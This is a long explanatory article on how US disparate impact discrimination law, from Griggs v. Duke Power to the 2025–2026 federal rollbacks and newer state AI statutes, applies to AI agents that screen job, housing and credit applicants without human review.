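# Disparate impact law and AI agents that decide without a human

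## Liability for effects, and decisions no person makes

Under the disparate impact theory of discrimination law, an employer, lender or landlord can be liable for a policy that treats everyone alike on paper. The policy is unlawful if it harms a protected group (people who share a trait the statute names, such as race, sex, age or disability) more than others and lacks an adequate justification, even if no one intended harm. The theory dates from a 1971 US Supreme Court decision and developed in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Some other federal statutes also cover discriminatory effects, while others cover only intentional discrimination.

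The more familiar theory is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The plaintiff must prove a discriminatory motive, though a court can sometimes infer one from the difference in treatment alone. Title VII, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and covers disparate impact in a separate subsection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a city that discarded the results of its tests, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise distinguished intentional discrimination from policies that are not intended to discriminate but disproportionately harm minorities.

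Both theories date from a time when people made employment decisions. Some employers now hand part or all of that work to AI agents, software that pursues a goal through several steps and chooses its own actions. If an agent rejects an applicant before any person has seen the file, a disparate treatment claim lacks the motive it requires. Disparate impact looks like the natural replacement because it never depended on motive. How well it fits depends on its other assumptions, most of which can be found in the 1971 case.

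### The diploma rule at Dan River

Duke Power ran a steam station at Dan River, North Carolina, where for years it hired Black workers only into the Labor Department. The best jobs in Labor paid less than the worst jobs in the four departments that operated the plant, according to the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which the U.S. government filed as an outsider supporting one side of the dispute. Everyone in those four departments was white, and no Black employee worked outside Labor until August 1966.

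Duke Power had required a high school diploma in its better departments since 1955, according to Martin's *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and in 1965 it extended the requirement to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. A lower court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* states that from July 1965, the month Title VII took effect, new applicants to any department except Labor needed both a diploma and satisfactory scores on two commercial tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. Applicants to Labor needed only a satisfactory score on a different test. The company later let existing workers without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing the Wonderlic and Bennett tests.

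Willie Griggs and twelve Black co-workers sued. The court of appeals found that the company had adopted the requirements without any intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court left that finding in place and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training. The finding looks generous given the plant's history and when the company introduced the tests. It also makes the case an unusually clear example of liability without intent, because the Court ruled unanimously against an employer whose good faith was no longer in dispute.

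In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the effects of the company's high school and testing requirements, then their usefulness. White applicants did far better on them than Black applicants, and the justices traced the gap to the inferior, segregated schools that the Black workers had attended. The gap alone would not have made the requirements unlawful, but the company had adopted both "without meaningful study of their relationship to job performance ability." A vice president testified that the company judged they would improve the workforce in general. Meanwhile, employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were doing satisfactory work and earning promotions in the departments that now required both. Duke Power lacked what was later called validation, meaning evidence that a selection procedure predicts or measures job performance.

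The company's requirement kept out more Black workers than white ones, and the company had no evidence that it was useful. The U.S. Supreme Court held that good intent "does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and have nothing to do with measuring ability. The employer had to show a manifest relationship between the requirement and the job. The Court added that employers could still use tests and that Title VII did not oblige them to hire a less qualified person because of that person's race.

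*Griggs*, the founding case of disparate impact law, was already about outcomes that no one decided one by one. Once the company had its diploma rule at Dan River, a clerk could turn away applicants who lacked a diploma without judging them individually. Liability attached to the decision to have the rule.

### Who has to prove what

Courts spent the next eighteen years working out the burdens of proof, and in 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court shifted them sharply in employers' favor. In *Wards Cove*, a case about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, the Court held that an employer defending a practice carried only a burden of production, meaning it had to offer some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. This matters in close cases because the side with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is unsure.

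Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The encyclopedia entry *Antidiscrimination Legislation* describes the Act as overruling parts of a series of decisions from that term, which many people saw as making discrimination claims harder to bring. The Act also wrote a three-step test into Title VII. The test uses the verb "demonstrates" for both sides, and the Act defines it as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion.

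The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact." Showing that the workforce is unequal is not enough. A plaintiff who challenges both a diploma rule and a test must show the effect of each, unless the elements of the employer's process are "not capable of separation for analysis," in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice. If the employer demonstrates that the practice did not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

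If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer loses the case unless it demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Courts still disagree about how much necessity that phrase requires.

An employer that proves business necessity can still lose if the plaintiff shows a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same need with a smaller disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it. The U.S. Code does not define this concept directly but refers to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

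Duke Power would have lost at the business necessity step. The gap in results was clear and came from two easily identified requirements, and the company had no study to justify them, so a court would not have reached the question of alternatives. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, describes the same order of proof for disparate impact claims generally, with the defendant's "valid interest" in place of Title VII's reference to the job. That is roughly how the scheme applies to a lender or a landlord.

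Another provision bars employers from using business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. An employer whose screening system predicts job performance very well might therefore defeat a disparate impact claim but still lose a disparate treatment claim.

### From sorting to running the whole process

"Automated hiring" covers arrangements that raise very different legal problems. The arrangements differ in whether they keep a human decision point, a step at which a person can change the outcome before it reaches the applicant.

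In the simplest arrangement, software sorts applications by criteria that a person picked. Sarah Bana, a co-author of a study of hiring algorithms, gave the examples of requiring a college degree or three years of experience when Smith (2026) interviewed her team for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Duke Power used the same kind of rule, and *Griggs* applies to the software version without much adjustment because a person chose the criterion and anyone can read it.

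A system that recommends candidates goes further, because the criteria are no longer a person's. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes the usual pipeline. Applications go to the vendor that supplies the system, the vendor's machine learning models make predictions, and the employer receives a label for each person, "recommend" or "do not recommend." Newer products automate more of the work but keep the same division of labor. In Workday's product sheet *Meet Talent Acquisition Agent* (2026), the AI agent finds and grades candidates, books the interviews and prepares the interviewers, and a fictional recruiter called Sean "decides who moves forward." Workday is a large maker of personnel software, and rejected applicants have sued it over its screening tools.

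A real recruiter in Sean's position may not be the one deciding. Cronyn, a product marketer at the recruiting-software company Workable, describes an AI agent that searches for candidates, screens them, contacts them and delivers a scored shortlist, all on its own. If the recruiter interviews only people on the shortlist and never opens the other files, the software has rejected everyone else without human review, even if it never sends a rejection. This can happen through a change in the recruiter's habits alone, with no change to the software.

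The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. The main finding of its *Recruitment rewired* is that many employers are likely relying on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement and with legal or similarly significant effects on applicants. Most of these employers did not believe they were doing so. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), they thought their tools supported decisions, but in practice the tools were making them. The ICO does not object to automation as such. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) credits automation with handling large numbers of applications quickly and consistently, and notes that a 2025 statute made it easier for British firms to make decisions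 without human involvement.

American recruiters tend to deny that this happens. Built In, a technology careers site, reports them saying that applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications, have no authority to remove a candidate. Applicants point to rejections that arrive within minutes or in the middle of the night. Both could be right if the software can't formally reject anyone but recruiters do whatever its ranking suggests. The ICO's findings are about Britain and don't show how often that happens in the United States, but they are a good reason not to treat an employer's description of its process as proof that a person decided.

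In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems behave in the real world, opened a shop in San Francisco run entirely by an AI agent called Luna. The founders described the hiring in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). Luna wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, made offers to a handful and rejected the others. The founders watched and did not intervene, even when Luna rejected people they would have liked to hire. One reason it gave was a candidate's lack of retail experience.

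Andon Labs has repeated the arrangement in a café. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the café's lead AI agent advertised for a barista, screened the resumes, held the phone interviews and extended the offers. A café the company runs in Sweden has since passed a government labor inspection. The San Francisco workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. All this is weak evidence about the labor market, because it covers only a few hires, the company itself is the source, and the founders call the shop an experiment and not a model for other stores. The shop does show that the arrangement exists and takes very little to set up.

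### The hiring example

A shop with a couple of employees is too small for the kind of statistics that disparate impact cases rely on, so a larger hypothetical example with simple facts is useful.

An employer uses a vendor's AI agent to fill a number of similar jobs, which makes the employer the deployer. The agent reads all 4,000 applications, interviews some of the applicants by automated chat, and sends out the offers and rejections. Nobody at the employer sees an application, a chat or a decision before the applicant gets the answer. The employer's instructions mention no protected trait.

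Suppose one of the rejected applicants suspects discrimination and goes to a lawyer. In an ordinary disparate treatment case, the lawyer would question the manager who said no, read the manager's emails and compare how the manager treated other people. Here no manager made the decision. The AI agent may have left a written reason, as Luna did, but a court would have to decide what such a reason is evidence of.

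A Duke Power vice president could testify about why the company wanted diplomas, and his explanation did the company a lot of damage. No witness can explain why the AI agent preferred one of the 4,000 applicants to another. An applicant bringing a disparate impact claim under Title VII doesn't have to identify a decision-maker, because the claim depends on whether the employer "uses" a practice. It is harder to say whether the vendor is also liable.

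A diploma rule is the same every day and for everybody, but Luna's standards seem to have varied. One founder said that it sometimes offered people the job about three minutes into the call, while at other times its standards were so high that it rejected candidates with very good resumes. If the AI agent in the hiring example behaves like that, the applicant has to identify the "particular employment practice" when there may not have been a constant one. The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to subjective judgments in 1988, so an employer whose supervisors promote people on instinct can't escape a disparate impact claim by pointing out that it has no fixed rule. The exception for processes that can't be separated into parts for analysis could also cover an AI agent. Both rules date from before software exercised this kind of discretion.

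People still make choices that shape these decisions, but they make them earlier. Someone set the AI agent's goal, and it matters whether the agent is looking for the applicants who will perform best, stay longest, or most resemble the current staff. Someone chose the records that shaped the model and the parts of each application that the agent reads. Someone wrote the instructions on how many applicants to interview, what experience to prefer, and when to stop. Someone also decided to deploy the agent, with or without testing it first, and to leave out any human decision point. At Andon Labs, the founders signed the lease, wrote the prompt, and chose not to intervene while Luna made the offers.

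Duke Power lost because of choices like these. It adopted a screen without checking it and then kept it in place, and an employer that switches on an untested AI agent is in much the same position. But Duke Power picked the diploma and could tell a court exactly what it required. The employer in the hiring example picked a goal and some instructions, and may be unable to describe the pattern of preferences the AI agent used to sort the 4,000. That ignorance hurts the employer when it has to prove business necessity, because it carries the burden. But the applicant must first identify a particular practice, and at that stage the employer's ignorance helps the employer.

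## Finding a law that still reaches effects

To sue over disparate impact, a rejected applicant in the hiring example has to find a statute that covers the decision and allows liability for effects. She also needs the right to enforce it herself, because federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases and several have repealed the rules they used to enforce. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, advises that the theory remains viable, despite the title. "Death" is about right for one of the six main federal statutes, possibly right for another, and wrong for the other four.

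### What an administration can withdraw

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that Congress wrote the statutes and that neither a president nor an agency can repeal them. An agency can repeal the regulations it wrote to carry out a statute, and it can change its enforcement policy, or which cases it chooses to bring, almost overnight. Nearly everything the federal government withdrew in 2025 and 2026 was a regulation or an enforcement policy.

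The federal withdrawal from disparate impact enforcement began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. It directs agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as they can and to give its enforcement low priority. According to Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, the order also tells agencies to reconsider pending cases and old consent decrees, and to look into overriding state laws. Because the order instructs federal officials, it gives an employer no defense in a private lawsuit.

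The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces credit discrimination law against many lenders, has said it will no longer pursue disparate impact claims in any context. It announced this in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, and Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) dates the change to August 7, 2026. The FTC also agreed to modify some of the obligations that earlier settlements had placed on car dealers. However, the commissioners acknowledge in a footnote that the statement binds neither the agency nor the public and does not override any federal, state or local law.

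Two June 2026 opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on what the law is, carry more weight. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, advises the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal job discrimination statutes, that its disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), dated three days later, advises the FTC that the main credit statute covers only intentional discrimination.

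Agencies follow such opinions, but courts don't have to. Epstein Becker Green reads the June 9 opinion as binding only the EEOC, which asked for it, and Banks and colleagues add that it cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments. Employers could easily miss this if they rely on the Justice Department's announcement, which said businesses could use aptitude tests and criminal background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because outcomes differ between groups. A judge hearing a private lawsuit can disagree. Title VII does protect an employer that relies in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC itself, so formal EEOC guidance taking the same position would give employers more protection than the opinion does.

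### Jobs

The applicant in the hiring example has the strongest legal basis under Title VII, whose text has named disparate impact and set out the three-step test since 1991. The law covers employers with at least 15 employees. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. The agency may investigate but cannot block her lawsuit, and when it closes a charge it issues a notice that lets her go to court. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close the charges that rested only on disparate impact, which left those workers free to sue. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) confirms that the June opinion did not remove that right either.

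She does lose the EEOC's power to investigate, which lets it demand an employer's records before anyone sues. The applicant knows only about her own rejection, one result out of 4,000. She can ask the employer for the other results only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Title VII also gives private lawyers little reason to help, because a plaintiff who proves disparate impact can win back pay and a court order, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. According to Banks and colleagues, such cases were scarce even before the federal withdrawal.

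Suppose the applicant is 58 and suspects that the AI agent prefers recent graduates. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Supreme Court held that the Act allows claims based on effects. Whether job applicants can bring such claims depends on where they live.

The age act forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone because of age, but the lead opinion in *Smith* treated that clause as covering only intentional discrimination. Claims about effects rest on a neighboring clause, which forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. That clause does not mention applicants, although the matching clause in Title VII covers "employees or applicants for employment."

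Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have concluded that job applicants are therefore not covered. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (Eleventh Circuit, 2016), résumé screeners were given guidelines to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid anyone with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (Seventh Circuit, 2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a legal job advertised for people with three to seven years of experience and no more, and the company hired a 29-year-old. An employer might easily put either set of criteria in an AI agent's prompt.

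The federal trial court in California hearing the lawsuit against Workday disagreed in 2026 and allowed applicants to bring age claims based on effects. Its reading has some support, since the clause protects "any individual," and Title VII's version did not mention applicants either when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs*. But a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. For now, applicants in Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin, Florida, Georgia and Alabama cannot bring the claim under federal law, and applicants elsewhere can try. Employers also have an easier defense than under Title VII, because they win if they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

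The federal campaign has mostly left the age act alone. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address it, reasoning that age is not constitutionally suspect in the way race is. The same is true of disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act is unusually direct: an employer's criteria are discriminatory if they "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability," unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

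The words "an individual" make this statute a good fit for decisions by an AI agent. Suppose an applicant in the hiring example has a condition that slows her typing, and the AI agent marks down slow replies in its chat interviews. She only needs to show that the criterion screened her out because of her disability, so she doesn't need selection rates for all 4,000 applicants. The employer may also owe her a reasonable accommodation, such as a phone interview. Her problem is finding out that reply speed counted, since it's possible that nobody at the employer knows.

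### Homes and loans

The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, although no provision names them. The case concerned where a state agency had steered tax credits for low-income housing. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or sell a home "or otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or another protected trait, and the Court reasoned that "otherwise make unavailable" refers to results. It also noted that nine federal appeals courts had already accepted such claims when Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that Congress did not change the wording.

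The Court added limits. A plaintiff must trace the disparity to a specific policy and cannot rely on a statistical imbalance alone, and a landlord must be allowed to explain the interest its policy serves. A tenant turned away by a landlord's AI agent can still bring this claim. She has two years to sue and, unlike a job applicant, doesn't need to go to an agency first.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had its own disparate impact regulation since 2013. In January 2026 it proposed to remove the regulation (HUD, 2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD did not call disparate impact claims invalid and would leave that question to the courts. In August HUD extended the plan to its rules for organizations it funds and reopened the proposal for comment on those changes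 until October 9. No final rule had followed by early December, so the regulation was still in effect.

Repeal would remove HUD's written statement of who must prove what, but courts were deciding these cases before HUD wrote it. HUD's enforcement policy has already changed. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination.

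Claims about effects are much less secure in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 makes it unlawful for a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex, age and several other traits. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognized claims about effects. Support for those claims came from congressional committee reports of the 1970s, which cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows them.

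The Office of Legal Counsel applied the test from *Inclusive Communities*, under which a court looks for statutory wording about consequences. Title VII and the age act refer to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the housing act has the phrase "otherwise make unavailable." The credit act has no similar wording. In 2018 the same office had told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, that it could reasonably read the credit act to cover effects. The office attributes the change to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which requires courts to find the best reading of an unclear statute instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one.

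The office's argument is stronger, but the question isn't settled. The Supreme Court allowed effects claims under the housing act's section on home loans, which also lacks the phrase about consequences. The office answers that the Court took that section's meaning from the section next to it, and that the credit act has no such section to draw on. Three federal appeals courts have assumed that effects claims exist under the credit act without deciding the question. The office also quotes Winnie Taylor, a scholar who defends these claims but concedes that the textual analysis in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them.

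The consumer bureau has since rewritten Regulation B, deleting every reference to an effects test. The new rule was published on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued on May 27, arguing that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts (NFHA, 2026). One of the country's oldest civil rights groups has filed a second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

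A person refused credit by an AI agent can still sue under the Act and argue that it covers effects. After *Loper Bright*, the judge owes no deference to the old regulation or the new one. But the Act shields a creditor that acted in good faith in conformity with an official rule of the bureau, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that deployed an AI agent after July 21, 2026 and never tested its effects could argue that it conformed to the rule in force at the time. If that argument works, the change in Regulation B could protect lenders during the years of litigation over the rule, whatever the outcome.

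Mortgage borrowers can still bring effects claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. The doubt about effects claims mainly concerns car loans, credit cards, student loans and small business credit.

### Programs that take federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals, universities and public housing authorities. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies had issued regulations that also barred discriminatory effects. For decades, a person harmed by a funded program could try to enforce those regulations in court.

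The Supreme Court ended private suits over discriminatory effects under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving its driver's license test only in English. Private plaintiffs could still sue for intentional discrimination, but only the agencies could enforce the rules on effects. Effects claims therefore depended on the agencies keeping those rules. The Justice Department repealed its rule in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

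If a federally funded hospital's AI agent turns away patients of one national origin more often than others, and nobody intended it, those patients have no claim under Title VI. Once the agency that funds the hospital repeals its disparate impact rule, the agency has no claim either. HUD cites the difference between what private plaintiffs and agencies can enforce as one reason for repeal.

### The constitutional attack

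A future administration could restore most of these rules and policies, but it could not undo a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution forbids liability for effects. The June 9 opinion lays out the argument for such a ruling.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection stops the government from treating people differently by race. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the guarantee does not forbid neutral laws merely because they have unequal effects. The government also may not push private parties into discrimination that it could not practice itself. The Office of Legal Counsel applies these principles to disparate impact liability. It argues that nearly every job requirement falls more heavily on some group, so an employer that fears liability for effects will watch its racial numbers and adjust its decisions to improve them. Its main example is *Ricci*,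 in which New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion test because of the racial pattern in the results. The office concludes that Title VII's disparate impact provision is constitutional only if unequal effects serve as evidence of likely intent and employers have an easier time justifying their practices.

The method comes from *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided in April 2026. Louisiana had added a second majority-Black district to its congressional map after lower courts found that a map with only one probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act by diluting Black votes. Other voters challenged the new map and won. Congress had amended section 2 in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by showing discriminatory results, but the Court read the section to impose liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred."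 Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had turned an effects test into a purpose test. The Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution" in an unsigned order five weeks later.

Banks and colleagues, law professors who support disparate impact liability, regard section 2 as perhaps the clearest instruction Congress ever gave to pay attention to racial effects. If it couldn't survive intact, they see no obvious reason why other effects provisions would. They note that *Callais* does not by its terms change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, but they expect courts to extend its reasoning to other statutes.

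There are good reasons why it might not. A remedy under section 2 is usually an electoral district drawn with race in view, but an employer that loses a disparate impact case can drop the practice for everyone. Duke Power, for example, could have stopped requiring diplomas without sorting any workers by race. Title VII also gives employers a business necessity defense, which has no direct equivalent in section 2. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court considered the same danger, that employers and developers might turn to quotas, and responded with safeguards while keeping liability for effects.

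The office's reading is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Liability in that case cannot have depended on likely intent, because the Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had no intent to discriminate. The office replies that Duke Power's history of segregation still made intent a serious risk. That may be true, but the Court didn't explain its decision that way. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues more broadly that the opinion contradicts decades of court rulings and Title VII itself.

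These points reflect an underlying disagreement about whether paying attention to racial outcomes is itself racial discrimination. Banks and colleagues distinguish three situations: an AI system produces unequal outcomes, it does so by relying on proxies (neutral-looking variables that carry information about race), or a person sees the disparity and acts to reduce it, for example by choosing a different model. A person considers race only in the third situation, which is the one the constitutional attack targets.

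Scholars were arguing about this long before *Callais*. Richard Primus concluded in 2003 that equal protection does not forbid disparate impact statutes. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in 2020 that courts would probably treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Pauline Kim replied in 2022 that correcting a model with race in mind need not classify anybody by race, so courts should not apply their strictest review.

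If the Supreme Court sides with the Office of Legal Counsel, the ruling would hurt private plaintiffs as well as agencies. The Office's argument is strongest for race. It applies less easily to sex, where courts use a more lenient test, and hardly at all to age or disability, so *Callais* poses little threat to an applicant's disability claim.

### State law

States have their own discrimination statutes, and several have made clear that theirs cover discriminatory effects and automated decisions. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare remain enforceable (NFHA, 2026). State law also covers smaller employers than federal law does. California's employment statute applies to employers with five or more employees, and the Illinois and New Jersey statutes have no minimum for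 most claims.

California's rules on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law, including liability for effects, to software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence. The record-keeping rule could matter a great deal to the applicant in the hiring example, because the AI agent's records may be the only account of what happened. California also accepts effects claims based on age, an issue on which the federal courts are split.

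New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover credit and housing as well as jobs, so they apply to some loans where the federal credit act may no longer help. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring and other job decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Connecticut passed a law on automated employment decisions in 2026.

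Colorado's 2024 statute required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact, in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature first postponed the law to June 30, 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices and explanations and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general enforces the new law, and private parties cannot sue under it.

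The federal government has tried to displace laws like these. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump singled out Colorado's statute in an executive order and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute without the support of an act of Congress or a court ruling. Ordinary discrimination law is also harder to attack as AI regulation, because it covers decisions by managers as well as AI agents. But state laws are still open to the constitutional argument, because the Equal Protection Clause applies to the states.

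The European Union and Great Britain have a close counterpart called indirect discrimination. EU directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbid a neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer or service provider can justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Claimants don't have to prove intent and can bring the claim themselves. The EU's rules on race extend to housing and services, while its rules on age, disability and religion mostly cover only employment. British law also covers services for most traits.

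| Law | Sector | Effects claim in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Jobs | Yes, in the statute's text | Applicants and workers after an EEOC charge; the EEOC has stepped back |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Jobs, from age 40 | Yes for employees; courts split on applicants | Individuals after an EEOC charge; the EEOC |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Jobs | Yes, including for one person screened out | Individuals after an EEOC charge; the EEOC |
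| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* | Individuals directly in court; HUD puts intent cases first |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Uncertain; Regulation B now excludes it | Individuals in court; the consumer bureau and the FTC reject effects claims |
| Title VI | Federally funded programs | Only where an agency still has an effects rule | The funding agency; individuals can sue only over intent |
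| California employment law | Jobs | Yes, including automated decisions | Individuals; the state's civil rights agency |
| New Jersey discrimination law | Jobs, housing, credit and more | Yes, under the 2025 rules | Individuals; the state's civil rights agency |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Jobs, for the AI provision | Yes, including use of AI | Individuals after a state charge; the state |
| Colorado's AI statute, from January 2027 | Hiring, lending and other major decisions | No private claim | The attorney general |

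## Deciding whether the claim is about intent or effect

An applicant who can prove intentional discrimination doesn't need disparate impact law, which is under attack. Under Title VII, she can also win more money. But intent is hard to prove when, as in the hiring example, no person looked at her file.

Her lawyer can plead both theories in one complaint. It still pays to sort the case early, because intent calls for prompts, emails and design documents, while effects call for selection rates. Four questions do most of the sorting:

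1. Did a person give the system a rule that uses the protected trait? That is disparate treatment, even if software applies the rule.
2. Did a person pick a proxy in order to shut the group out? That is also disparate treatment, but the plaintiff must prove the purpose.
3. Did the AI agent rely on the trait without instructions to do so? Lawyers disagree about which theory fits.
4. Did the deployer learn of a disparity and carry on? Knowledge alone leaves the plaintiff with disparate impact.

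If every answer is no, only a claim about effects remains.

### A rule that uses the trait

Three companies trading as iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) alleged that in 2020 they programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. According to Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers, one applicant entered her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

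No person judged those applications, but the age limits were in the software, so nobody had to search for a motive. The reason for the limits would hardly have mattered. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had kept fertile women out of jobs with lead exposure, and the Supreme Court held that a policy that openly sorts by sex is disparate treatment even when the employer means well.

The companies denied the allegations and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on them. The settlement forbade the companies to ask for birth dates. If they ever hire American tutors again, they must also interview the people they allegedly rejected because of age. Withholding birth dates works well against a fixed cut-off but poorly against an AI agent, which could work out an applicant's age from a graduation year.

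The equivalent in the hiring example would be a line in the prompt telling the AI agent to prefer applicants under 40. The employer's instructions contain nothing like that, but her lawyer should also ask for the vendor's instructions and settings, which the employer may never have seen.

### A proxy someone chose

An instruction can target a protected trait without mentioning it. At a May 2024 hearing in *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge described a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but whose customers don't know this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in its 2024 decision that Workday's lawyer agreed an employer would have to know about such a filter before it could be sued for intentional discrimination. Only the vendor has a discriminatory purpose here, so an intentional discrimination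 claim depends on whether the vendor is liable as the employer's legal agent.

In the leading case on proxies and purpose, Massachusetts ranked every qualified veteran ahead of every other candidate for state civil service jobs. Helen Feeney, who had worked for the state for 12 years, passed several examinations but kept ranking below male veterans with lower scores. Women made up less than two percent of the state's veterans, according to *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, an encyclopedia entry on the case.

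In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld the veterans' preference by seven votes to two. The majority asked whether the criterion was based on sex, openly or covertly, and if not, whether its unequal effect reflected a purpose to discriminate. They considered veteran status neutral, partly because the law also disadvantaged many men who had never served.

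A filter against historically Black colleges would probably be harder to defend than a preference for veterans. A state can have many reasons to reward military service, but it is hard to think of a business reason to reject the graduates of all those colleges and nobody else.

Most proxies are less obvious. Suppose the employer in the hiring example tells the AI agent to favor recent graduates. The Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper* (1993) that an employer acting on a feature other than age does not commit disparate treatment, even if the feature usually correlates with age. It left open whether an employer does so by choosing the feature because it expects to target older people. An email saying "we want young faces, so ask for recent graduates" would therefore support a claim of intent, while one saying "we need people who learned the current software" would leave the applicant with a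 claim about effects, even if the prompt, the AI agent and the 4,000 results were identical.

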